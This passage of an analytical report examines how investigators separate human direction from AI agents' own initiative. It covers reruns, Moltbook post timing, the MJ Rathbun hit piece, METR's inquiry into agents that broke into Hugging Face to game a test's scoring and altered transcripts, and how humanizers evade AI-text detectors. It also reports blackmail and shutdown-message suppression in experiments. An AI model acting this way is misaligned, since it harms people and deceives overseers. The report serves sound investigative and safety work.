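An investigator could also have a model read the transcript and predict what a rerun would show. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested such predictions against thousands of real prompt edits, each measured over 30 new responses. Frontier models predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour with an AUC of about 0.8, and tools that read the tested model's internal activity did not improve this. The test left out edits with middling effects, which are probably the hardest to predict. Such predictions can help an investigator choose which reruns to do first, but they are a poor substitute for reruns that are affordable. A complete investigation cost only $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, although most of the prompts were ordinary chats, and long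 agent runs would cost far more.

### What happens when the situation changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run counterfactual tests on a much larger scale. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 factors across 11 simulated settings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. It measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one setting, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended shutting the AI down.

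Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an AI that pursues aims of its own. They included whether the AI had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or consult people. The researchers set the factors at random and fitted a logistic model:

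log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for the model and setting, and each c is the effect of one factor F. Using odds accounts for the starting point, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%.

In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, stated goals, conflicts of goals, warnings against misaligned actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. A stated goal or a conflict had an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything mattered little, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences. Strategic and non-strategic factors each accounted for about half of what the 12 factors together explained, not half of all the behaviour.

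These results suggest that a line like "don't ask" can change what an agent does, but that real effects are often much smaller than in the invented backup runs, where the odds of deletion rose 33-fold. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 12% deletion rate to only 17%. An investigator would need nearly 800 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

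Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they altered the settings until some appeared. This method can mislead incident investigators too. If they adjust a prompt until the agent misbehaves and then remove one line, they will often see less misbehaviour simply because the first result was partly luck. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. But their settings are still unusually likely to provoke bad behaviour, and some models' outputs included statements that they seemed to be in a test. The effects could therefore differ in ordinary use.

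### Two instructions that work together

Removing one instruction at a time can miss its influence when another instruction would have been enough. Suppose the operator's rules say to keep no backups older than 90 days, and the user types "delete the old backups". If the agent deletes them in 90% of runs with either instruction or both, removing just one changes nothing. An investigator who tested each removal separately could wrongly conclude that neither instruction mattered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a guide to investigating worrying behaviour by AI models, warns that a factor can seem to have no effect until the investigator removes another one with it.

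The opposite problem arises when an agent deletes the backups only if it has both a 20% savings target and permission to act without asking. Removing either one then prevents nearly all the deletions, so each seems fully responsible for them. The table gives invented deletion rates for both situations.

| Instructions present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
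| Operator's only | 90% | 5% |
| User's only | 90% | 5% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

Shapley values, from game theory, split the total effect among the instructions by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have been added. If either instruction alone is enough to produce the full effect of 85 points, the operator's adds 85 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of 42.5. The user's also averages 42.5, so the two shares add up to 85.

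*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this kind of average to the steps of an agent's run. In a simulation where two steps had to go wrong together, the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91 to those steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. The effects measured by testing one step at a time added up to more than the total. Järviniemi and colleagues used the same kind of average to divide explanatory power between strategic and non-strategic factors.

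The shares don't show how the instructions combined. In the right-hand column of the table, each instruction adds nothing when it comes first and 85 points when it comes second, so the shares are again 42.5. But by withdrawing her instruction, the operator could have prevented most of the deletions if both instructions were needed, and none if either was enough. An investigator should report the rates for all four combinations as well as the shares.

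The shares also depend on how the investigator counts instructions. If the operator had written her 90-day rule in two separate files and either copy was enough, she would be credited with two thirds of the effect instead of half. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of instructions. Ten instructions have 1,024 combinations, or 51,200 runs at 50 runs each, so Shah samples some of the orderings at random.

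Some methods don't allow for shared causes. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 1,300 agent runs and gave each exactly one primary cause, partly to keep the labels consistent. A method could therefore score perfectly on that test without ever dividing responsibility between two people.

### Permission without a request

The instruction "Be bold, don't ask" accounts for 70 points in the invented runs, even though it does not mention backups. Real experiments have also found large effects from lines that did not ask for the behaviour that followed. Karvonen and colleagues traced one model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass safety review to a system-prompt line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86%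 of runs. Removing a line that told it to consider what its situation meant for pursuing its goals cut this to 18%.

Further variations can help show what effect a permission had. The investigator could add "check with me before deleting data" to the standing instructions. If the agent then asks first, it would probably have respected that limit in the original run, but the operator never set it. The investigator could also run other models with the original instructions. If most of them moved the backups to cheaper storage, the deletion would owe much to this model's own tendencies. If nearly all of them deleted the files, the operator would find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

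### When the rerun is not like the original

Editing a transcript can create a situation the agent would never have encountered. If the investigator deletes "don't ask" but leaves the agent's remark "I've been told not to ask", the record contradicts itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to models' reasoning in blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage these acts had almost no effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, sometimes stopping the behaviour entirely. It is therefore safer to remove an instruction at the start and let the agent regenerate everything after it.

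Removed ideas can also come back. Macar and colleagues sometimes had to regenerate the reasoning several times before an idea stayed out of it. Similarly, an agent that cannot open the web page with the backup tip may find the same advice on another page. The deletion rate would then barely change, but this would not show that outside advice was irrelevant, so the investigator would have to block every page with that advice.

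Sometimes the original conditions no longer exist. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that an investigator needs at least the message history and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the agent used live services. In the backup case, the files are gone, the billing figures have changed and someone may have rewritten the web page. The investigator can replay saved tool results for the original steps, but if the agent takes a different route in the rerun, it will need results nobody saved. A language model can simulate them, though this makes the rerun less realistic. The developer may also have withdrawn or updated the model, and Shah notes that the outputs of hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness.

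The best check on the reconstruction is to rerun the agent with nothing changed before removing any instructions. If the agent deletes the backups in 41 of 50 runs, the reconstruction at least reproduces the behaviour. If it does so in only 1 of 50, the original run may have been a fluke or the reconstruction may be missing something important, and removing instructions will not show which explanation is right.

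### Why a cause is not the same as direction

Many of the causes Karvonen and colleagues found were details no one had meant as instructions. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline.

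The same could happen with the backups. Suppose the finance worker mentions that her director hates waste, and deletions become much more common. Her remark is a cause, perhaps the largest one, but she has not set deletion as a goal, required it or approved it. The decision to treat old backups as waste would still be the model's initiative.

An order can also be clear direction but have little effect. With "don't ask", the invented agent already deletes the backups in 41 of 50 runs without anyone ordering it to. If the user types "delete the old backups" and the count rises to 50 of 50, the order has an effect of 18 percentage points, far below the 70 for "don't ask". Ranking the two people by the size of their effects would therefore put the operator first, even though the user directed the deletion and the operator only permitted it.

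## What happened when investigators tried to tell directed agents from autonomous ones?

To rerun an agent, investigators need its instructions, model and tools. In two well-known cases from early 2026, outsiders had at most part of the instructions and worked mainly from public traces such as the times of posts. The first case was Moltbook, a forum for AI agents whose strangest posts made headlines as signs of machine initiative. The second was MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a software maintainer. In a third case, in August 2026, investigators from the evaluation group METR could read the transcripts of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

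Investigators could often tell from the public traces that software had made a post, but not whether a person had asked for it. They learned much more from the transcripts about why the agents acted, but not where the agents' tendency to act that way came from.

### Timing the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents there were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. It was unclear how much of this the agents had come up with themselves.

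Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the times at which agents posted. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule known as its heartbeat. At each heartbeat the agent reads the site, may or may not post, and goes dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who prompted it whenever she felt like it would make the intervals uneven. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

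CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Li classifies agents by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Agents with a CoV below 0.5 are classed as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Suppose an agent's last six posts came 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the CoV is 0.16 and the agent counts as autonomous. If the gaps were instead 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours, the mean would still be 4 hours, but the standard deviation would be 5.5 hours and the CoV 1.4, so the agent would count as human-influenced.

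The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts needed for a classification. The method classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, so the method's error rate is unknown.

Li concludes that people were behind most of the themes that went viral, partly because none of six such themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. That is weak evidence, because only four of the six first posters had posted enough to be classified. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 51%).

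### Other reasons for an uneven rhythm

Agents that nobody is prompting can also post unevenly, partly because they may not post at every heartbeat. If an agent posts with probability p at each heartbeat, the CoV of the gaps between its posts approaches √(1 − p) over a long run. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to be classified as autonomous.

Lewis (2026) replies to Li in *Autoreflection* with several more causes. An agent may respond to a mention, wait for a rate limit to pass, run out of paid tokens, or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down. The table shows what some invented patterns would score.

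| Posting pattern | CoV | Li's class | Did a person ask for the posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts every 4 hours, day and night | 0 | Autonomous | No |
| Agent wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | Unclear | No |
| Agent posts hourly from 9:00 to 17:00, while its owner's laptop is on | 1.77 | Human-influenced | No |
| Owner writes adverts and has the agent post one every 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous | Yes |

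The last row is the bigger problem for detecting human direction. People write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, so a post made on a regular schedule can be exactly what a person wanted. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own Moltbook agents, each of which woke every 20 minutes and followed the same seven steps, written by the researchers. When sessions hit rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts disturbed the timing but had nothing to do with what the agents posted, which the researchers directed through instructions that never changed.

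Other researchers have taken uneven timing as a sign of automation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day sample of Moltbook. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, defined as a CoV of 0.7 or more. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. No person works at that speed, so the researchers concluded that software was sending posts and comments in batches. Their sample differs from Li's, which left out comments and included much quieter agents. But if either a person or a script can produce a high CoV, investigators can't use it to tell the two apart.

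*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) also uses timing to study a marketplace where agents advertise jobs for people. It treats bursts of adverts, such as one account's 20 adverts with a median gap of 28 seconds, as a sign of automation. It also warns that people can post through the same software channel as agents, so a post that arrives that way is not necessarily an agent's own idea.

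Very short gaps between posts are better evidence than uneven ones, particularly when the texts are long. Lewis found that an agent called eudaemon_0 posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed them into the site one after the other. Lewis's rule is that regular timing can prove that an account is automated, but irregular timing can't prove that a person is behind it. This seems right, but it only concerns automation. The gaps could have been just as short if eudaemon_0's owner had told it to comment on everything it read.

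The two approaches can conflict, as one of the viral themes shows. Li traces talk of consciousness on the site to a post of 28 January about "error correction" in several fields, and takes its sophistication as a sign of careful human writing. Lewis cites what is probably the same post, "Error Correction is Everywhere", by an agent named Dominus. That night Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment, so software was running the account at least some of the time. A person could still have written the post about error correction or asked for it.

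Timing is more useful for showing that several accounts belong together. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the first ten days of Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four. This is plausible, although separate scripts watching for new posts might also comment close together, and the accounts' comments were more varied than those of a typical agent. Even if Li is right, the timing doesn't show who thought of any particular comment.

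### The shutdown as a test

Li's main check on the method uses an outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline, and the site returned about 44 hours later with every agent's login reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents under close human control to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

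The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% of agents that the study puts in the same class. It matches the first version of the paper, dated five days earlier, in which Li found irregular timing in 2,877 of 7,807 authors. That version covered ten days instead of fourteen and required only three posts. Li changed the method in the revision but kept the old comparison. Using 54.8% instead would cut the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, but that may also be wrong, because the 87.7% is the same in both versions too. Both figures need to be recalculated with the same method.

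The outage may also have caused the irregularity it was supposed to confirm. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, apart from one interruption of 44 hours. With ten ordinary gaps, its coefficient of variation (CoV) is 1.5, so it counts as human-influenced. It would need 77 ordinary gaps to bring the CoV below 1, but a fourteen-day study with a 44-hour outage can contain only 73. Unless Li removed the outage from the calculation, no four-hourly agent that kept posting through the study could have counted as autonomous. The methods section mentions removing only gaps of less than a second. If the outage was left in, the early returners would look irregular whether or not a human was directing them, because every agent that posted both before the outage and straight after it had this long gap. Agents that left earlier or joined later did not.

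Li also gives two accounts of which agents came back first. In the abstract, it was the human-influenced agents. Later, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and explains that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged. The outage was a weak test of the method if either order counts as support, and even scheduled agents needed someone to reconnect them.

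Even the length of the outage is doubtful. Li's times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart, not 44. Li also counts 101 comments by the four linked accounts on 2 February, and Lewis quotes posts from 1 and 2 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around the same two days, so either the dates are wrong or the outage was only partial.

Li also takes the fall in anti-human posts after the restart, from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts, as a sign that people had been keeping the theme alive. But the theme could have faded on its own, and the tens of thousands of agents that joined in the meantime may have written about other things. The phrase "my human" also became about four times less common. That phrase came from the site's own instructions to agents, so Li does not attribute its decline to people, which suggests that a fall after the restart can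 have other causes.

Li says that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The data and code are public, so someone could repeat the analysis with the outage removed.

### Did the content agree with the timing?

If timing reveals human involvement, agents with uneven timing should also show more of its other signs, and in the first version of the paper they did. Li scored posts for promotional language, reports of completed tasks and forced talk about being an AI. The average score rose from 0.057 for the most regular agents to 0.118 for the least regular. Li argued that the timing classes would not be related to content in this way if they reflected only random variation.

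In the revised version, the relationship between timing and content is gone (P = 0.20), with an estimated strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The characteristics of the owners' X accounts, which had also agreed with timing in the first version, no longer did. Li now concludes that timing and content capture separate kinds of human involvement. This could be true, since a person can schedule adverts or prompt thoughtful posts at odd hours. But by the first version's reasoning, the result would also be expected if timing had little to do with human involvement. The revised test used simple pattern matching, which may have been too crude to detect a weak relationship, so the result is inconclusive.

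Li also reports that once agents start replying to one another, a person's influence halves in less than one step down a chain of replies. The study mainly measured the length of the comments. In threads started by supposedly human-influenced agents, the average fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 words two replies down, while in threads started by autonomous agents it fell from 67 to 38. This does not necessarily show that the person's influence faded, because shorter comments may still be about what the first poster wanted to discuss.

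Dividing behaviour between agents and owners leaves out the site, which gave every agent instructions. Before the outage, 17.2% of posts used the "my human" phrasing, and the site's instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to such instructions in 40 days. New limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately. General encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had no effect until the site made it a step in the checklist that agents carried out at each heartbeat. Some behaviour that looked like an agent's initiative or an owner's wish therefore came from the site's instructions.

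The 15.3% and 54.8% are best read as the shares of agents with even and uneven posting times. They are not reliable estimates of how many agents acted on their own.

### Who was behind the attack on a maintainer?

The MJ Rathbun case concerns a single post, but much more is known about it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from the agent because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. A 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. It accused him of prejudice and insecurity and mixed facts about him with invented details. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

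The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval, and 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved it. He assigned the remaining 5% to a human posing as an agent, either by writing the post or by producing it in an ordinary chatbot session.

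The table separates two questions that the evidence bears on very differently.

| Evidence | Did the operator direct the attack? | Was there an agent at all? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Almost no help | Strong evidence of an agent |
| Two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession | Almost no help | Strong evidence that a model wrote them |
| AI-style prose | Almost no help | Some evidence, though a chatbot user could paste in the same prose |
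| Different apostrophes in the agent's posts and the operator's statement | Almost no help | Slight evidence |
| Misspelt lines in the personality file | Slight evidence about who set the agent's tone | Almost no help |
| The operator's denial | Slight evidence against | Slight evidence of an agent |
| An apology and no further attacks | Slight evidence against | Almost no help |

The agent's activity record on GitHub, a site where developers share code, shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, and it does make it very unlikely that a person carried out each step. But an operator can send an order in a few seconds, and the GitHub record would look the same. Shambaugh says in the same post that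 it is still unclear whether the operator directed the attack.

The prose is similarly weak evidence. The agent's posts had many dashes, headings and short leading questions, while the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. Like the style detectors discussed earlier, this difference helps show who worded each text but not who asked for it.

The agent's posts also use plain apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses curly ones, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and copied it over. This supports the idea that the statement and the attack came from different writers, or at least different programs, but it is not evidence of what the operator had told the agent to do.

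### The personality file

The operator also published the agent's personality file, where small details of writing are more useful as evidence. It includes the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Always support the USA 1st ammendment". Language models rarely make such mistakes unprompted, so a person probably typed those lines. The standard OpenClaw file, which Lewis quotes, has the line "You're becoming someone" where the agent is described in this one as important and a god.

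However, the file contained an invitation for the agent to update it, and many of its other lines read as if a model had written them. Shambaugh's 75% therefore covers two possibilities, without separate odds for each. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made itself more combative by editing the file over time. The operator could not say when two of the most relevant lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed.

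Both lines contain a hint of human origin. The one about free speech has the misspelling "ammendment". In the copy The Shamblog published, "Don't stand down" and the sentences after it have curly apostrophes, like the operator's statement, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Someone may have written that passage in another program and pasted it in. But the agent had spent time on Moltbook and could have copied either line from there.

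Even if the operator wrote every line, the file contains no instruction to attack anyone. It has instructions to push back and "call things out", along with the rule "Don't be an asshole". In the terms used for the deleted backups, this is closer to permission than to a request. It could have made the attack much more likely while leaving the choice of a personal attack to the model.

### A missing "not"

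The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, read literally, is an admission. Just before it, the operator denies instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, and just after it, the operator denies reviewing the post before it appeared.

The operator more likely left out the word "not". The sentence comes between two denials, and "or how to respond" is a phrase that usually follows a negative. The operator also describes sending messages such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me", which would make little sense from someone dictating the replies. The statement has other slips, including "rather then". The Decoder reported the statement as a denial without mentioning the odd sentence.

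This reading still relies on the operator's own description of those messages. No outsider has seen them, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to deny it. The agent's own account doesn't help much. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that it was told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident. But Shambaugh notes that, in the same comment, the agent also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance, and he advises readers not to rely on it much.

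### What the odds rest on

Shambaugh's odds make an autonomous attack 3.75 times as likely as a directed one. The physical traces are about equally likely under both explanations, so they barely affect that ratio. It depends mainly on judgements about people: that owners of OpenClaw agents are often hands-off, that someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have had the agent apologise, as it did within the 59 hours, and that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral.

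Other facts suggest that the operator directed the attack. The operator kept the agent running for six days afterward and remained anonymous. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, which could have given the operator a motive. Shambaugh, however, thinks outsiders were more likely responsible for the coin. A careful reader could accept all the evidence and still put the chance of a directed attack at 10% or 40%.

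The 5% estimate for a human posing as an agent rests partly on a misunderstanding. Shambaugh supports it by citing a Tsinghua University study as finding that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of activity on Moltbook. The study is Li's, and the 54.8% it reports is the share of classifiable agents with uneven posting times. Those agents are about 10% of all the agents in the data, and many may have been running without any human help. Correcting the mistake would lower the 5%, which was already small because the activity record makes a human imposter unlikely.

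Better records could have narrowed the range considerably. *Acting with AI* (2026), which argues that the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted, lists the operator's prompts, scheduled tasks, blog drafts and records of which model was running. Some of these may never have existed in one place, because the operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The switching also makes a counterfactual test difficult, because an investigator would first have to find out which model wrote the attack. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote it.

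### An investigation with access to the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), this became clear only when Hugging Face's investigation was connected with OpenAI's.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. These records largely settled the immediate motive. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as outside their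 assigned tasks. Posting times and prose style could not have revealed either point. People had unintentionally contributed to the attack, because some of the assigned tasks were impossible.

The records had gaps, and the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Transcripts of the attack can show what the agents were trying to achieve, but explaining why they were willing to break into another company to do it would also require the training records.

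## How easily can attribution be defeated?

The Moltbook and MJ Rathbun investigators had incomplete evidence. Someone can also arrange evidence to mislead investigators, and what they have to disguise depends on their motive.

An operator whose agent has done damage benefits from blaming the model. The model did write the commands and the report, so she only has to hide her own part in the decision. A person who posts through an agent's account to impress readers with what the model can do has to make human prose pass for a model's. A user who wants credit for a model's ideas has to make the text, or the record of who suggested what, indicate that they were hers. Misattribution can also happen without a motive when a model misreports its instructions, as when agents wrote "I thought" about a diagnosis the user had supplied.

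Rewording a text defeats many style detectors, but imitating a particular person convincingly is still difficult. Hiding who directed an agent is easier than either, because it may not require changing any text.

### Rewording a model's text

Commercial detectors do very well on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. Researchers had shown by 2023 that paraphrasing could defeat the detectors of the time, and companies now sell "humanizers" that reword AI text to evade detection. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly leaderboards compare 11 to 14 of these tools.

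*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording affects the detection of AI-written essays, news, stories and introductions to scientific papers. Six models wrote the texts, which were then reworded by human editors, by three commercial humanizers and with two kinds of prompt. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.627. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the share of AI texts it caught fell from 81% to 31%. The commercial tools caused most of the drop. Fast-DetectGPT still recognised most of the texts that people had edited by hand, even though the editors had changed more than half of the content.

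Those texts came from older models such as GPT-4o, but text from newer models doesn't seem to be easier to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* ran five detectors on AI-styled rewrites by current models, and only one detector separated the rewrites from human text with an AUC above 0.8.

A second detector may not help much. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) put 2,568 academic abstracts through a humanizer. For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, where 1 means AI. Agreement between Pangram and GPTZero fell from 0.54 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

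### Imitating a person

Asking a model to write like a particular author can also hide that a model wrote the text. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (2026), rewriting 991 texts in the styles of 55 named authors lowered one commercial detector's average score from 67.9% to 11.2%. Of the 699 texts that originally scored at least 50%, only 10% still did after rewriting. Further training on an author's work has a similar effect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the detector Pangram flagged 97% of imitations by models that were only prompted, but 3% of those by models trained on the author's work.

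A model can pass for human much more easily than it can pass for a specific person. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models could imitate 100 Amazon customers. Each model was given three reviews by each customer and asked to write a new one in the same style. An imitation succeeded if software that compares writing styles rated it close enough to the customer's real reviews to suggest that the same person wrote them. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, while the other three models never succeeded.

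Gemini did well largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, although one prompt prohibited this. In a similar comparison, the customers' own reviews shared only 58 sentences with one another. An investigator who has the same samples could therefore expose many of Gemini's successes with a simple text search.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) found much the same with emails, text messages and tweets. GPT-4o rewrote texts in the style of private individuals, using four kinds of prompt, and six verification methods rejected most of the results. Elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request. Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than real texts by other people, probably because people repeat their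 favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o varied its vocabulary too much.

Famous authors are not necessarily easier to imitate. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) asked three older models for poems in the style of Whitman and Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Trump and Obama. Classifiers told the imitations from the originals with 90% to 97% accuracy, but they were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples per author, which few investigators will have.

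These experiments mostly used simple prompts, as a casual impostor might. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attempts at impersonation succeeded up to 78% of the time. Someone with enough at stake could therefore do much better than the 0% to 3% that most of the models achieved. Short texts are also easier to forge, since anyone can type "be bold, don't ask" exactly as the engineer would.

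### Rewording text with mixed origins

Paraphrasing especially hurts attempts to detect how much a model contributed. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to classify texts as human, lightly edited by AI, heavily reworked by AI, or fully AI. On news articles involving GPT-4o, it was right 98.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the test also included paraphrased versions of the AI-edited and AI-written articles, and to 66.5% with twice-paraphrased versions added.

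Paraphrasing weakened detection most in the two middle classes. When GPT-5.1 did the paraphrasing, the detector's F1 was 0.98 for fully AI articles but zero for heavily reworked ones, in which a model had reorganised facts that a person supplied. The detector therefore failed on the texts where credit is hardest to divide between person and model.

Finding the AI passages within an altered text is harder still. *DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested this on texts with small changes such as misspellings, along with unaltered ones. The best method found 46% of the AI passages, counting a passage as found if the overlap was at least 30%. GPTZero found 22%. The best method also labelled 98% of individual tokens correctly, so it must have missed mainly short passages or broken long ones into fragments. A high score on tokens therefore doesn't show that a method can reliably tell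 who wrote a particular sentence.

### What the defences recover

Triospect, the detector that Bao and colleagues built, adds a third score to their earlier method. Besides the original text and a simplified version that keeps its content, Fast-DetectGPT or another detector now also scores a version that keeps the style but changes the subject. From labelled examples, Triospect learns how common each combination of three scores is among human and AI texts, and calculates:

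P(AI | x) = f_AI(x) ÷ (λ × f_human(x) + f_AI(x))

Here x is the set of three scores, f_AI and f_human are the probability densities of x among AI and human texts, and λ is the expected number of human texts for each AI text. If a set of scores is four times as common among AI texts as among human texts, the probability that a text with those scores is an AI text is 80% when the two kinds are equally frequent (λ = 1) and 31% when human texts are nine times as frequent (λ = 9).

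The table shows results before and after rewording. The last three columns give the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate. "Mixed" tests include both original and reworded AI texts. Binoculars is another detector based on predictability. Raidar has a model rewrite a text and examines how much changes.

| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | Caught before | Caught after | Caught, mixed |
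|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 81% | 31% | 55% |
| Binoculars | 0.916 | 0.629 | 83% | 30% | 56% |
| Raidar | 0.929 | 0.911 | 77% | 41% | 19% |
| Triospect with Fast-DetectGPT | 0.960 | 0.850 | 84% | 44% | 63% |

Triospect recovers much of the lost AUC but still misses more than half of the reworded texts at the strict threshold. Raidar has a higher AUC than Triospect after rewording, but it catches far fewer texts in the mixed test, which is closer to what an investigator would face. Nearly all of Triospect's gain comes from the content score, since removing the expression score only lowers its AUC in the mixed test from 0.901 to 0.898.

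Another defence is to train a detector on altered text. When Zhao and colleagues added paraphrased examples to the training data, accuracy on the news test with single paraphrases rose from 77.0% to 94.8%. On paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which had produced none of the training examples, it rose from 62.1% to 86.9%. Accuracy did not fall on unaltered news, but it fell from 72.9% to 60.8% on unaltered introductions to scientific papers. That drop may be partly due to chance, because the collection began with only 204 human introductions and a detector trained on even more paraphrases scored 71.9%.

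### What the defences cost in false positives

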